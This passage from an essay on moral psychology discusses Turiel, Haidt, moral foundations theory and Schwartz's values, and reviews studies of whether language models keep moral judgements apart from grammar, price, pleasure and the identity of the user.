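This clever reply matters for anyone who wants a model to represent a community's morality. A model that learned only that the community condemns the meal would miss that the judgement might change if people stopped believing the meal caused harm.

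Jonathan Haidt asked people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities about acts meant to be harmless, such as a family eating their dog after a car had killed it. He also asked whether anyone was hurt. People in Recife, the poorest and least westernised of the cities, were more likely to treat such acts as moral offences than people in Philadelphia. But social class made a much larger difference than city, and poorer people in all three cities condemned more. Haidt asked whether someone should stop or punish the person but left out Turiel's question about authority, so his test differed somewhat from Turiel's. Turiel's group rejects punishment as a test of whether an offence is moral, since people also punish breaches of convention.

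Renatas Berniūnas and his colleagues later used questions closer to Turiel's, and still found that people often gave the moral pattern of answers about acts they themselves called harmless. Similarly, in Turiel's own research, many American students judged incest wrong in every country and regardless of the law, but justified this by appeal to nature, religion or custom. Turiel and his colleagues reserved the word "moral" for more typical cases, which looks more like a decision about terminology than a discovery.

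Shaun Nichols found that people thought it wrong for a dinner guest to spit in his own water before drinking it, even if the host had said this was fine. Nichols concluded that strong feelings such as disgust, and not only harm, make a rule seem independent of authority. But when Edward Royzman and his colleagues repeated the experiment and asked about harm, 71% of participants said the spitting affected the other guests badly.

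Other experiments used examples from adult life, such as whipping and slavery, and found fairly large departures from the pattern that Turiel's theory predicts for moral offences, though critics dispute their methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it an open question whether Turiel's definition holds across cultures. Harm and unfairness are clearly central to what people treat as moral, but many people seem to treat other matters as moral too.

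### Foundations, cooperation and conviction

Haidt and his colleagues later developed moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgement grows out of several universal concerns. *Do Binding Moral Foundations Predict a Hypothetical Moral Behavior?* describes care as arising from the need to protect children, fairness from the need to collaborate, and loyalty from the need to belong to a group. The other two concerns are purity and respect for authority, and some researchers add liberty. On this theory, Ana's relatives could morally condemn her departure as disloyal without thinking that she had harmed anyone or violated any rights.

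Hundreds of studies have used the theory's main questionnaire, but it has weaknesses. *Remapping the foundations of morality* found that existing statistical models of how its items group together fit the answers poorly. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* notes that several studies failed to reproduce the five foundations, especially outside Western societies. It is therefore safer to distinguish care and fairness, which centre on individuals, from the concerns that bind groups together than to rely on all five foundations separately.

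A person can also call authority relevant without seeing her own opinion as a moral one. Psychologists use "moral conviction" for the extent to which someone sees her attitude as based on morality. *Values in Context* (Teas, Hanson and colleagues, 2024) compared such convictions with the foundations in five studies of 3,327 people, covering four issues. If the theory were right, liberals' convictions should depend more on harm and fairness, and conservatives' more on loyalty, authority and purity. The political differences varied from issue to issue and often didn't match this prediction. Teas and colleagues conclude that the foundations may be better at predicting which side people take than whether they see the issue as moral, and that authority may be a conventional value.

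Measuring moral conviction spares researchers from deciding in advance which subjects are moral. If two people oppose a new casino, one because she thinks gambling is evil and the other because of the traffic, only the first opposes it out of moral conviction. The drawback is that the measure relies on each person's own use of the word "moral". It also implies that ambition can be a moral matter, since a person raised to think idleness shameful may value ambition out of moral conviction.

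The anthropologist Oliver Curry defines morality as a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurring problems of cooperation and conflict. He notes that rules about kinship, exchange and settling disputes appear in virtually all societies. His definition explains well why promises are a moral matter and private ambition usually isn't, because other people plan around a promise. But law and traffic rules also solve problems of cooperation, and it is unclear how Curry would exclude them. Some moralities also make cooperation harder, for instance by demanding revenge. A defender could say that these moralities are defective examples, just as a diseased heart that pumps badly is still a heart.

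Schwartz's *Universalism values and the inclusiveness of our moral universe* began with a preliminary study of which values people typically view as moral, which presupposes that they don't view all values that way. He then examined how widely people apply moral values. For each society, he counted how many of the values concerned with outsiders' welfare formed a separate cluster on his map of values. In some societies, these values mixed with moral values that people usually apply to their own group, which suggests that people who value "equality" may mean equality within their own group. A profile showing that someone rates justice highly may therefore not show whom they think justice protects.

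### How well values predict moral attitudes

Values and moral foundations overlap in a fairly regular way. *How and When Do Personal Values Guide Our Attitudes and Sociality?*, from Victoria University of Wellington, summarises a meta-analysis by Ronald Fischer. Fischer found that people who put self-transcendence (focusing on others) above self-enhancement (focusing on oneself) tend to give more weight to care and fairness, while those who put conservation above openness to change tend to give more weight to loyalty, authority and purity. He also found that these links depend on the context in which people live, so a developer who measured them in one country couldn't assume they would hold in another.

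People might hold their moral attitudes because of what they value themselves or because of what their society expects them to value. To try to separate these explanations, Vauclair, Fischer and colleagues (2015), in *What Kinds of Value Motives Guide People in Their Moral Attitudes?*, surveyed 1,456 students in Brazil, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Turkey and the United Kingdom. The students rated how important various values were to them and whether their society expected them to strive for each value or left them free to choose. They then rated how wrong suicide, euthanasia, prostitution, divorce and abortion were, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Country averages ranged from 2.12 in Finland to 3.83 in the Philippines.

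For both kinds of value rating, the researchers subtracted conservation scores from openness to change scores. They divided the values between two versions of the questionnaire and gave each version to about half the students. This let them check whether the results held with different people and different items. In the table, a negative correlation means people with higher openness scores had more lenient moral attitudes.

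| Correlation with strict moral attitudes | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own values | −.38 | −.53 |
| The values the person thinks society expects | −.10 | −.01 |
| The country's average for own values | −.40 | −.45 |
| The country's average for expected values | −.27 | −.28 |

Students' personal values predicted their moral attitudes much better than their views of what society expected. After the researchers accounted for age, gender, religiosity, politics and rating-scale habits, adding personal values raised the explained variation from 10% to 19% in one version and from 16% to 31% in the other. Adding each student's view of social expectations explained nothing more, but adding the national average for expected values raised the explained variation by about two percentage points in each version.

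This is another relation that holds among countries but not among individuals. Vauclair and colleagues explain it by applying Schwartz's argument about national averages to students' impressions of what society demands. They conclude that moral attitudes follow values that people have absorbed as social standards, not those that are only personal preferences.

Their data don't establish this. The national averages for personal and expected values were so strongly correlated (.85 and .67) that the researchers couldn't put both into one analysis. In separate analyses, the average for personal values added more, at seven and four percentage points. With only eight countries, almost anything else that distinguishes the Philippines from Finland could also explain the pattern. The method also treated students from the same country as independent, which makes such results look more certain than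 they are.

The five issues also concern sex, family and death, where traditional values have obvious implications. Openness to change might be much less predictive of a person's view of theft. The questionnaire also didn't check whether a student who called divorce "extremely wrong" would pass Turiel's test or regard this as a moral conviction. The students did rate how morally relevant each value was, but the article doesn't analyse those ratings.

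The result for individuals is firmer because it appeared in both versions. It suggests that moral attitudes and personal values are closely connected but far from identical, since a correlation of −.53 leaves about 72% of the variation unexplained. A chatbot with Ana's profile could make a reasonable guess about whether she disapproves of divorce, but the profile would give it no evidence about whether divorce is wrong.

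### Who can be mistaken

The difference between a value and a moral judgement affects whether a developer should model persons or groups. If Ana puts independence first and Ben puts tradition first, neither has to be mistaken. A chatbot can tell Ana that Toronto would suit her and tell Ben that the shop suits him, and both answers can be true. But suppose Ana thinks it would be acceptable to leave her father alone with the shop's debts, and Ben thinks it would be wrong. Ben is making a claim about what Ana may do, not about what suits him. If the chatbot told Ana that leaving was acceptable and told Ben that it was wrong, at least one of the answers would apparently have to be false.

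Personalisation therefore seems less suitable for moral questions than for questions about what to pursue, but a group profile doesn't solve the problem. If the profile shows that most people in Ana's country condemn children who leave, that is a fact about the country's morality in the descriptive sense. As the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, an outsider can accept such a description without drawing any conclusion about how to behave. Even Ana, who is a member of the group, would need a further argument to get from what her compatriots condemn to what she must not do.

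Relativists such as Gilbert Harman and Jesse Prinz reply that no further argument is available, because there is no universal morality for the chatbot to get right, only the moralities that societies and individuals actually have. Ben's judgement could then be true by the family's code and false by Ana's own, just as an act can be legal in one country and illegal in another. The chatbot's answers would no longer conflict if it said which code each one relied on. Relativism would also make groups more important to moral questions, since a group's code would help determine which moral judgements are true rather than merely being evidence about its members.

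This position is coherent and easily explains why moral disagreements persist. But Ana belongs to a family, a country and perhaps a religious community, and their codes may conflict. A relativist has to say which code counts, or accept that the same departure is right by one code and wrong by another and leave her to choose. Relativists also have trouble accounting for reformers. Someone who condemned slavery in a society that accepted it would have been mistaken by that society's code, although a relativist can answer that the reformer was appealing to deeper standards the society also held.

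David Wong defends a milder relativism. He thinks cultures can reasonably give different weights to justice and to responsibilities towards particular people, but that some moralities are still better than others, because morality has functions such as promoting cooperation and reducing harm. Gert, who was not a relativist, also accepted that people can rank harms differently without either side being wrong. On either view, several answers about how much Ana owes her parents could be acceptable, and a chatbot could reasonably take account of her values and her family's in choosing among them. But the man who wants to keep his wife from taking a job would be harming her, and neither his own values nor his neighbours' approval would be enough to make his plan acceptable.

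## Whether language models keep moral value apart from other value

To refuse that man while still helping Ana and Ben follow their own priorities, a chatbot has to distinguish how much a plan matters to a user from whether the plan wrongs someone. Philosophers dispute the criteria for this distinction, but researchers can test how models handle the many clear cases. A model might rate anything connected with a good deed too highly, or judge an act more harshly because something unrelated to it is unpleasant.

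### Good deeds, good sentences and expensive watches

*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tests whether language models keep moral goodness apart from grammatical correctness. Its first set of 68 sentences describes 17 actions, from donating a kidney to a stranger to selling fake cancer drugs, each in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, so that morality and grammar vary independently. A second set of 68 adds a background object to each action, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist that costs $25 in one version and $7,500 in another.

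Two groups of 67 native English speakers rated the first set from −10 to 10, one group for morality and the other for grammar. The two sets of average ratings correlated at only .05. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, was asked the same questions, and its moral and grammar ratings correlated at .46. For grammar, it gave −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to another about spending retirement savings on clean water.

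The table compares the models' grammar and price ratings with what those ratings should track and with human ratings of the action's morality, which should not affect them.

| Model | Grammar ratings and human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings and morality | Price ratings and real prices | Price ratings and morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | .72 | .45 | .30 | .73 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | .84 | .37 | .56 | .57 |
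| Gemma 3 27B | .80 | .40 | .81 | .14 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | .96 | .09 | .61 | .46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | .96 | .08 | .78 | .28 |

Closed models, whose internal workings are not public, did not show the grammar effect, but some of the smaller ones showed the price effect. In general, larger models were no less prone to either effect. The confusion ran in only one direction, as Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings correlated at .97 with people's and changed little in response to bad grammar or an expensive watch.

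Immoral and ungrammatical sentences are both fairly rare, so a model might simply give low ratings to unusual text. Cho and colleagues checked this with sentences that were about equally predictable to Qwen2.5 7B at every level of grammar, and the correlation was still .40.

The price result is less secure. The researchers asked for the economic value of each sentence, not specifically of the watch, so a model could reasonably have included the retirement savings or the kidney. People might have done the same, but the researchers used retail prices as the standard, so they didn't collect human estimates.

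To find the source of the confusion, Cho and colleagues looked at the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations for 48 sentences about good actions and subtracted the average for 48 about bad ones. The result is a direction, and a sentence's position along it indicates how morally good the model represents it as being. They found directions for grammar and price in the same way. One of the price contrasts was between a Fabergé egg and a plastic Easter egg.

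In one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the sentences' positions on the moral and grammar directions correlated at .75. Positions on the moral and price directions correlated at .37 in an early layer but at −.80 in a middle one, which is hard to explain if the model represents only one general kind of "good".

The researchers then interfered with the moral direction while the model was rating sentences:

new activation = old activation − 2 × (part of the activation along the moral direction)

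The researchers subtracted that part twice because subtracting it once, which would remove it, gave unreliable results. A moral score of 3 therefore became −3 instead of 0. At the best layer, the correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings and real prices rose from .20 to .55. Its grammar ratings also moved closer to people's in the middle layers, and its ratings of unrelated things, such as the size of animals, showed no consistent change.

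This is good evidence that moral information had been interfering with the other judgements. It is less convincing as a repair, because the intervention reversed the signal rather than removing it, and also damaged the model's moral judgement. In the middle layers, the correlation with human ratings of 464 moral scenarios fell from .92 to .68.

Versions of the models that were not trained as assistants had the same overlap. Cho and colleagues therefore suspect that the overlap comes from ordinary text, where people call deeds, meals and sentences "good".

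But these tests cover grammar and price, not personal values. A model could pass both and still treat Ana's ambition as selfishness, or Ben's attachment to tradition as a virtue that everyone should have.

### Pleasure, prudence and manners

Pleasure is on Schwartz's list, and it affects some models' moral verdicts. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, irrelevant stories before moral questions, some about pleasant things like a picnic and some about unpleasant things like a foul smell. In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing the right action by an average of more than 30 percentage points.

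Pleasant and neutral stories also made this model worse, so much of that drop was not due to unpleasantness. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by roughly 10 points in the most affected model. Unpleasant stories also made three small open models more likely to call other people's everyday actions wrong, but had no significant effect on GPT-4.1's verdicts on those actions.

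*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) comes closer to addressing the difference between morality and personal values. The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. One phrase in each pair is better, either morally or by the standards of prudence (the person's own interests), etiquette, aesthetics or evidence. Five people who didn't know the purpose of the study rated the pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 on which at least four agreed.

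They tested 14 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. In each model, they looked for attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, whose output affects moral answers. They copied a head's output from one version of a phrase into the other and measured how far the answer moved. They then compared the ten most important heads in each model across the different kinds of pair:

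ratio = heads' share of the total effect on moral pairs / their share on pairs about other standards

The ratio was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't, whereas a ratio well above 1 would suggest components specialised for morality. Disabling the heads weakened the models' preference for the better version by a fifth to a quarter, whether the standard was moral or not. Without the word "morally", the same heads mattered just as much for phrases in which something good or bad merely happened to someone.

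Yet the models can tell the standards apart. When the researchers gave them a few examples and asked what a phrase was "a matter of", the models favoured the same standard as the human raters 81–92% of the time. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also cites work in which researchers read moral foundations from models' activations. But this information seems to contribute little to the models' verdicts, since removing the direction associated with moral words weakened moral preferences by only 2–11% in seven of eight models.

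Using the same machinery for moral and other value doesn't have to make a model confuse them. But it suggests how a model could classify cruelty as a moral matter and still rate grammar lower when the content is cruel. The models in Liga and colleagues' study often gave harm to others more weight than the same harm to oneself, so their answers reflected one typical difference between morality and prudence. The study doesn't cover ambition or tradition, and it is uncertain whether much larger models work in the same way.

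### Verdicts on which people disagree

Even a model that identifies a moral question may answer it differently from people. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared models with users of a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. To make it harder for models to rely on memorised discussions, the researchers had a model rewrite the posts and kept only those it no longer identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human verdicts, or about 32 per dilemma.

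They asked each model about a dilemma as many times as there were human verdicts and calculated

gap = |share of people who say "acceptable" − share of the model's answers that say "acceptable"|

If 55% of people think Ana may leave and a model gives that answer 95% of the time, the gap is 0.40. The average gap was about 0.25 for OpenAI's models, 0.28 for Anthropic's and 0.22 for a panel that combined ten models. The models' answers were close to people's when nearly everyone agreed. In the dilemmas that divided people most, the gap grew to about 0.34 for OpenAI's models and 0.30 for the panel, often because a model kept giving the same verdict, usually "acceptable". These models are from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better or worse.

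As with the distances between models and countries, a large gap may only mean that a model answers consistently. When people split 55 to 45, anyone who always gives the same verdict has a gap of at least 0.45. The measure also can't show which verdict is right.

Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons that people and models gave. A classifier found 3,783 different value expressions in these explanations. A program grouped them into 73 clusters, which five annotators corrected and merged into 60. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of all mentions in the models' explanations but 35.2% in people's. Nine of the ten were the same for both, but models mentioned autonomy far more, at 22.3% compared with 5.5%.

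The researchers call all 60 clusters moral values, even convenience, prosperity and self-care. People who defend a choice as convenient may mean that it was harmless and therefore theirs to make, not that convenience is a moral value. The researchers count this reason in the same way as an appeal to justice.

To bring models closer to people, the researchers calculated how often people mention each value when discussing a given topic. For each answer, they drew a few values at random, favoring common ones, and prompted the model to judge the dilemma by them. For a family dispute, they might draw autonomy with a weight of 0.5, care with 0.3 and harmony with 0.2.

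The average gap fell from 22 percentage points to 8, and from 31 to 5 in divided dilemmas. The top ten values' share of mentions dropped to 51.3%. Profiles based on moral foundations brought no improvement. The test somewhat favoured the method because the profiles came from explanations in the same dataset.

Changing the values in a prompt can change a model's moral verdicts as well as its advice about what suits someone. Varying the values is useful for predicting how a crowd will judge Ana, but it is a poor way to advise her, since the verdict she receives would depend on which values the program happened to draw. Russo and colleagues suggest giving users a single answer that presents several perspectives.

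### When the verdict depends on who is asking

A user can change a model's moral verdicts without mentioning values. For *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026) held 12,000 conversations with GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In each one, the user mentioned one of 20 professions, discussed the work in neutral terms, and then asked how wrong an act was, from 0 to 100. The researchers took the ten acts from Bernard Gert's rules of common morality, such as those against killing, deceiving and breaking promises, and repeated every combination of model, profession and act 30 times.

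They then calculated how much of the variation in each act's ratings came from differences between professions, using the same idea as the intraclass correlation.

| Act | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving | 73% | 61% |
| Breaking the law | 62% | 31% |
| Depriving someone of pleasure | 54% | 34% |
| Breaking a promise | 43% | 46% |
| Killing | 37% | 11% |

A high percentage can go with a tiny shift if a model's ratings hardly vary. Gemini's ratings for killing averaged 99.5, so the differences between professions were trivial. But for breaking the law, the professions with the harshest and most lenient average ratings were 36 points apart in GPT-4.1 mini and 22 in Gemini. Repossession agents and debt collectors tended to get harsher ratings for it than community organisers. For users in some professions, such as judges, GPT-4.1 mini rated breaking the law as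 worse than killing, which is hard to defend on any view of morality.

Some of the other shifts may be reasonable. The question gave no circumstances, so a model had to imagine them. It might take "breaking the law" to mean a peaceful sit-in when the user is a community organiser and taking bribes when the user is a judge, and those acts differ in how wrong they are. A profession can also create duties, so a doctor who ignores an injured stranger may do something worse than a car salesperson who does the same.

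The shift is an error if only the person asking changes, not the facts of the case. Ana and Ben should get the same verdict on whether it would be wrong for Ana to leave, whatever their jobs or value profiles. If they ask what would make Ana happy, the answer should depend on her values but not on which of them asked.

Where people can reasonably weigh harms differently, a chatbot can fairly start from the user's view, as long as it tells her it is doing so. But even a relativist would need better evidence of a user's moral code than a passing mention of her job.

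Fourie and colleagues ask how much verdicts for different users may acceptably differ, and suggest studying how social roles shape human morality to find an answer. Such research could show how much people's judgements vary with their roles, but not how much they should vary. The experiment also had no neutral condition, because the models assumed a profession even when the user didn't give one. It therefore can't show which professions moved the ratings away from a model's usual view. Both models are small and answered without reasoning first.

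### Separate labels for values and morals

Developers who want to check thousands of answers need a program to label them. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) keeps values and morals apart by using a separate set of labels for each theory, including Schwartz's ten values, the moral foundations and Gert's ten rules. A language model reads a text and marks every label in one set that applies. Marking the whole set at once worked better than asking about each label separately, probably because knowing that a text concerns loyalty, for example, helps the model decide whether it concerns authority.

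Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, can be misleading for such programs. If a value occurs in 3% of sentences, a program that never finds it is 97% accurate. Researchers therefore often report

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the program's positive labels that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. A perfect program scores 1, and one that never finds the value scores 0.

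| Labels | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moral foundations | Social norms of a kind not used in training rival programs | Accuracy 0.60 |
| Schwartz's ten values | Chatbot answers of a kind not used in training rival programs | Accuracy 0.87 |
| Schwartz's ten values | Arguments from the United States | F1 0.44 |
| Gert's ten rules | Clear-cut moral scenarios | F1 0.41–0.81, depending on the rule |

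The texts in the first two rows differ too much to show that values are easier to detect than morals. Chen and colleagues advise against relying on labels for individual texts and consider totals across many texts more reliable. People also disagree about such labels. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), which tests whether models can detect moralising language, describes the task as inherently subjective.

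A text can have labels from both a set of values and a set of moral foundations. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) classifies a statement that neighbours have a moral duty to share essential resources in a crisis as benevolence on Schwartz's list and as care and fairness among the moral foundations. A developer needs both kinds of label, because "benevolence" alone would not distinguish this claim about duty from a remark that someone enjoys helping her neighbours.

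Other projects merge moral value with other kinds of value. Yeste and Rosso (*Human Values in a Single Sentence*, 2026) trained programs to find Schwartz's 19 values in about 74,000 sentences from news articles and political manifestos. They define a sentence as having "moral presence" if it expresses any of the 19, so a sentence about pleasure or personal success counts as moral. Their program detected it with an F1 of 0.73. That is only a little better than labelling every sentence as moral, which would score about 0.67 because half of them express some value. Their best system for identifying the individual values had an average F1 of 0.33.

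*D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) scores models' answers to 10,000 everyday dilemmas for "value alignment" on a single scale from 0 to 100. The dilemmas involve justice and human rights but also professionalism and development. An overall score can't distinguish excusing an injustice, which is arguably a moral mistake, from putting less weight on professionalism, which may just reflect different priorities.

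### Testing ambition against a broken promise

A developer could adapt Cho and colleagues' design to test whether a model confuses morality with personal values. The developer would write four versions of Ana's message, in which she is either ambitious or not, and either breaks a promise to do the shop's accounts or has promised nothing. The model would then answer two separate questions on a scale from 0 to 10. The ratings here are invented.

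| Ana's message | How well would leaving suit her? | How wrong would leaving be? |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious, promised nothing | 9 | 1 |
| Ambitious, breaks a promise | 8 | 7 |
| Not ambitious, promised nothing | 3 | 3 |
| Not ambitious, breaks a promise | 2 | 9 |

This model gives weight to the broken promise, which adds 6 points to its rating of how wrong leaving is. But it also rates leaving as 2 points less wrong when Ana is ambitious, as if wanting success were a partial excuse. The same test with tradition in place of ambition would show whether the model rates an act as more wrong when the person doesn't care about custom.

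The developer would also need people's ratings. Some people regard ambition as a moral matter, so a 2-point difference might accurately reflect human opinion, and the developer would then have to decide whether the model should reflect it.

If Ben sends the same four messages about Ana, the developer can see whether the verdict depends on who is asking. The developer should also record which values the model mentions in its explanations, separately from its verdicts, because a model could cite a wide range of values and still excuse the broken promise, or condemn it while mentioning only honesty.
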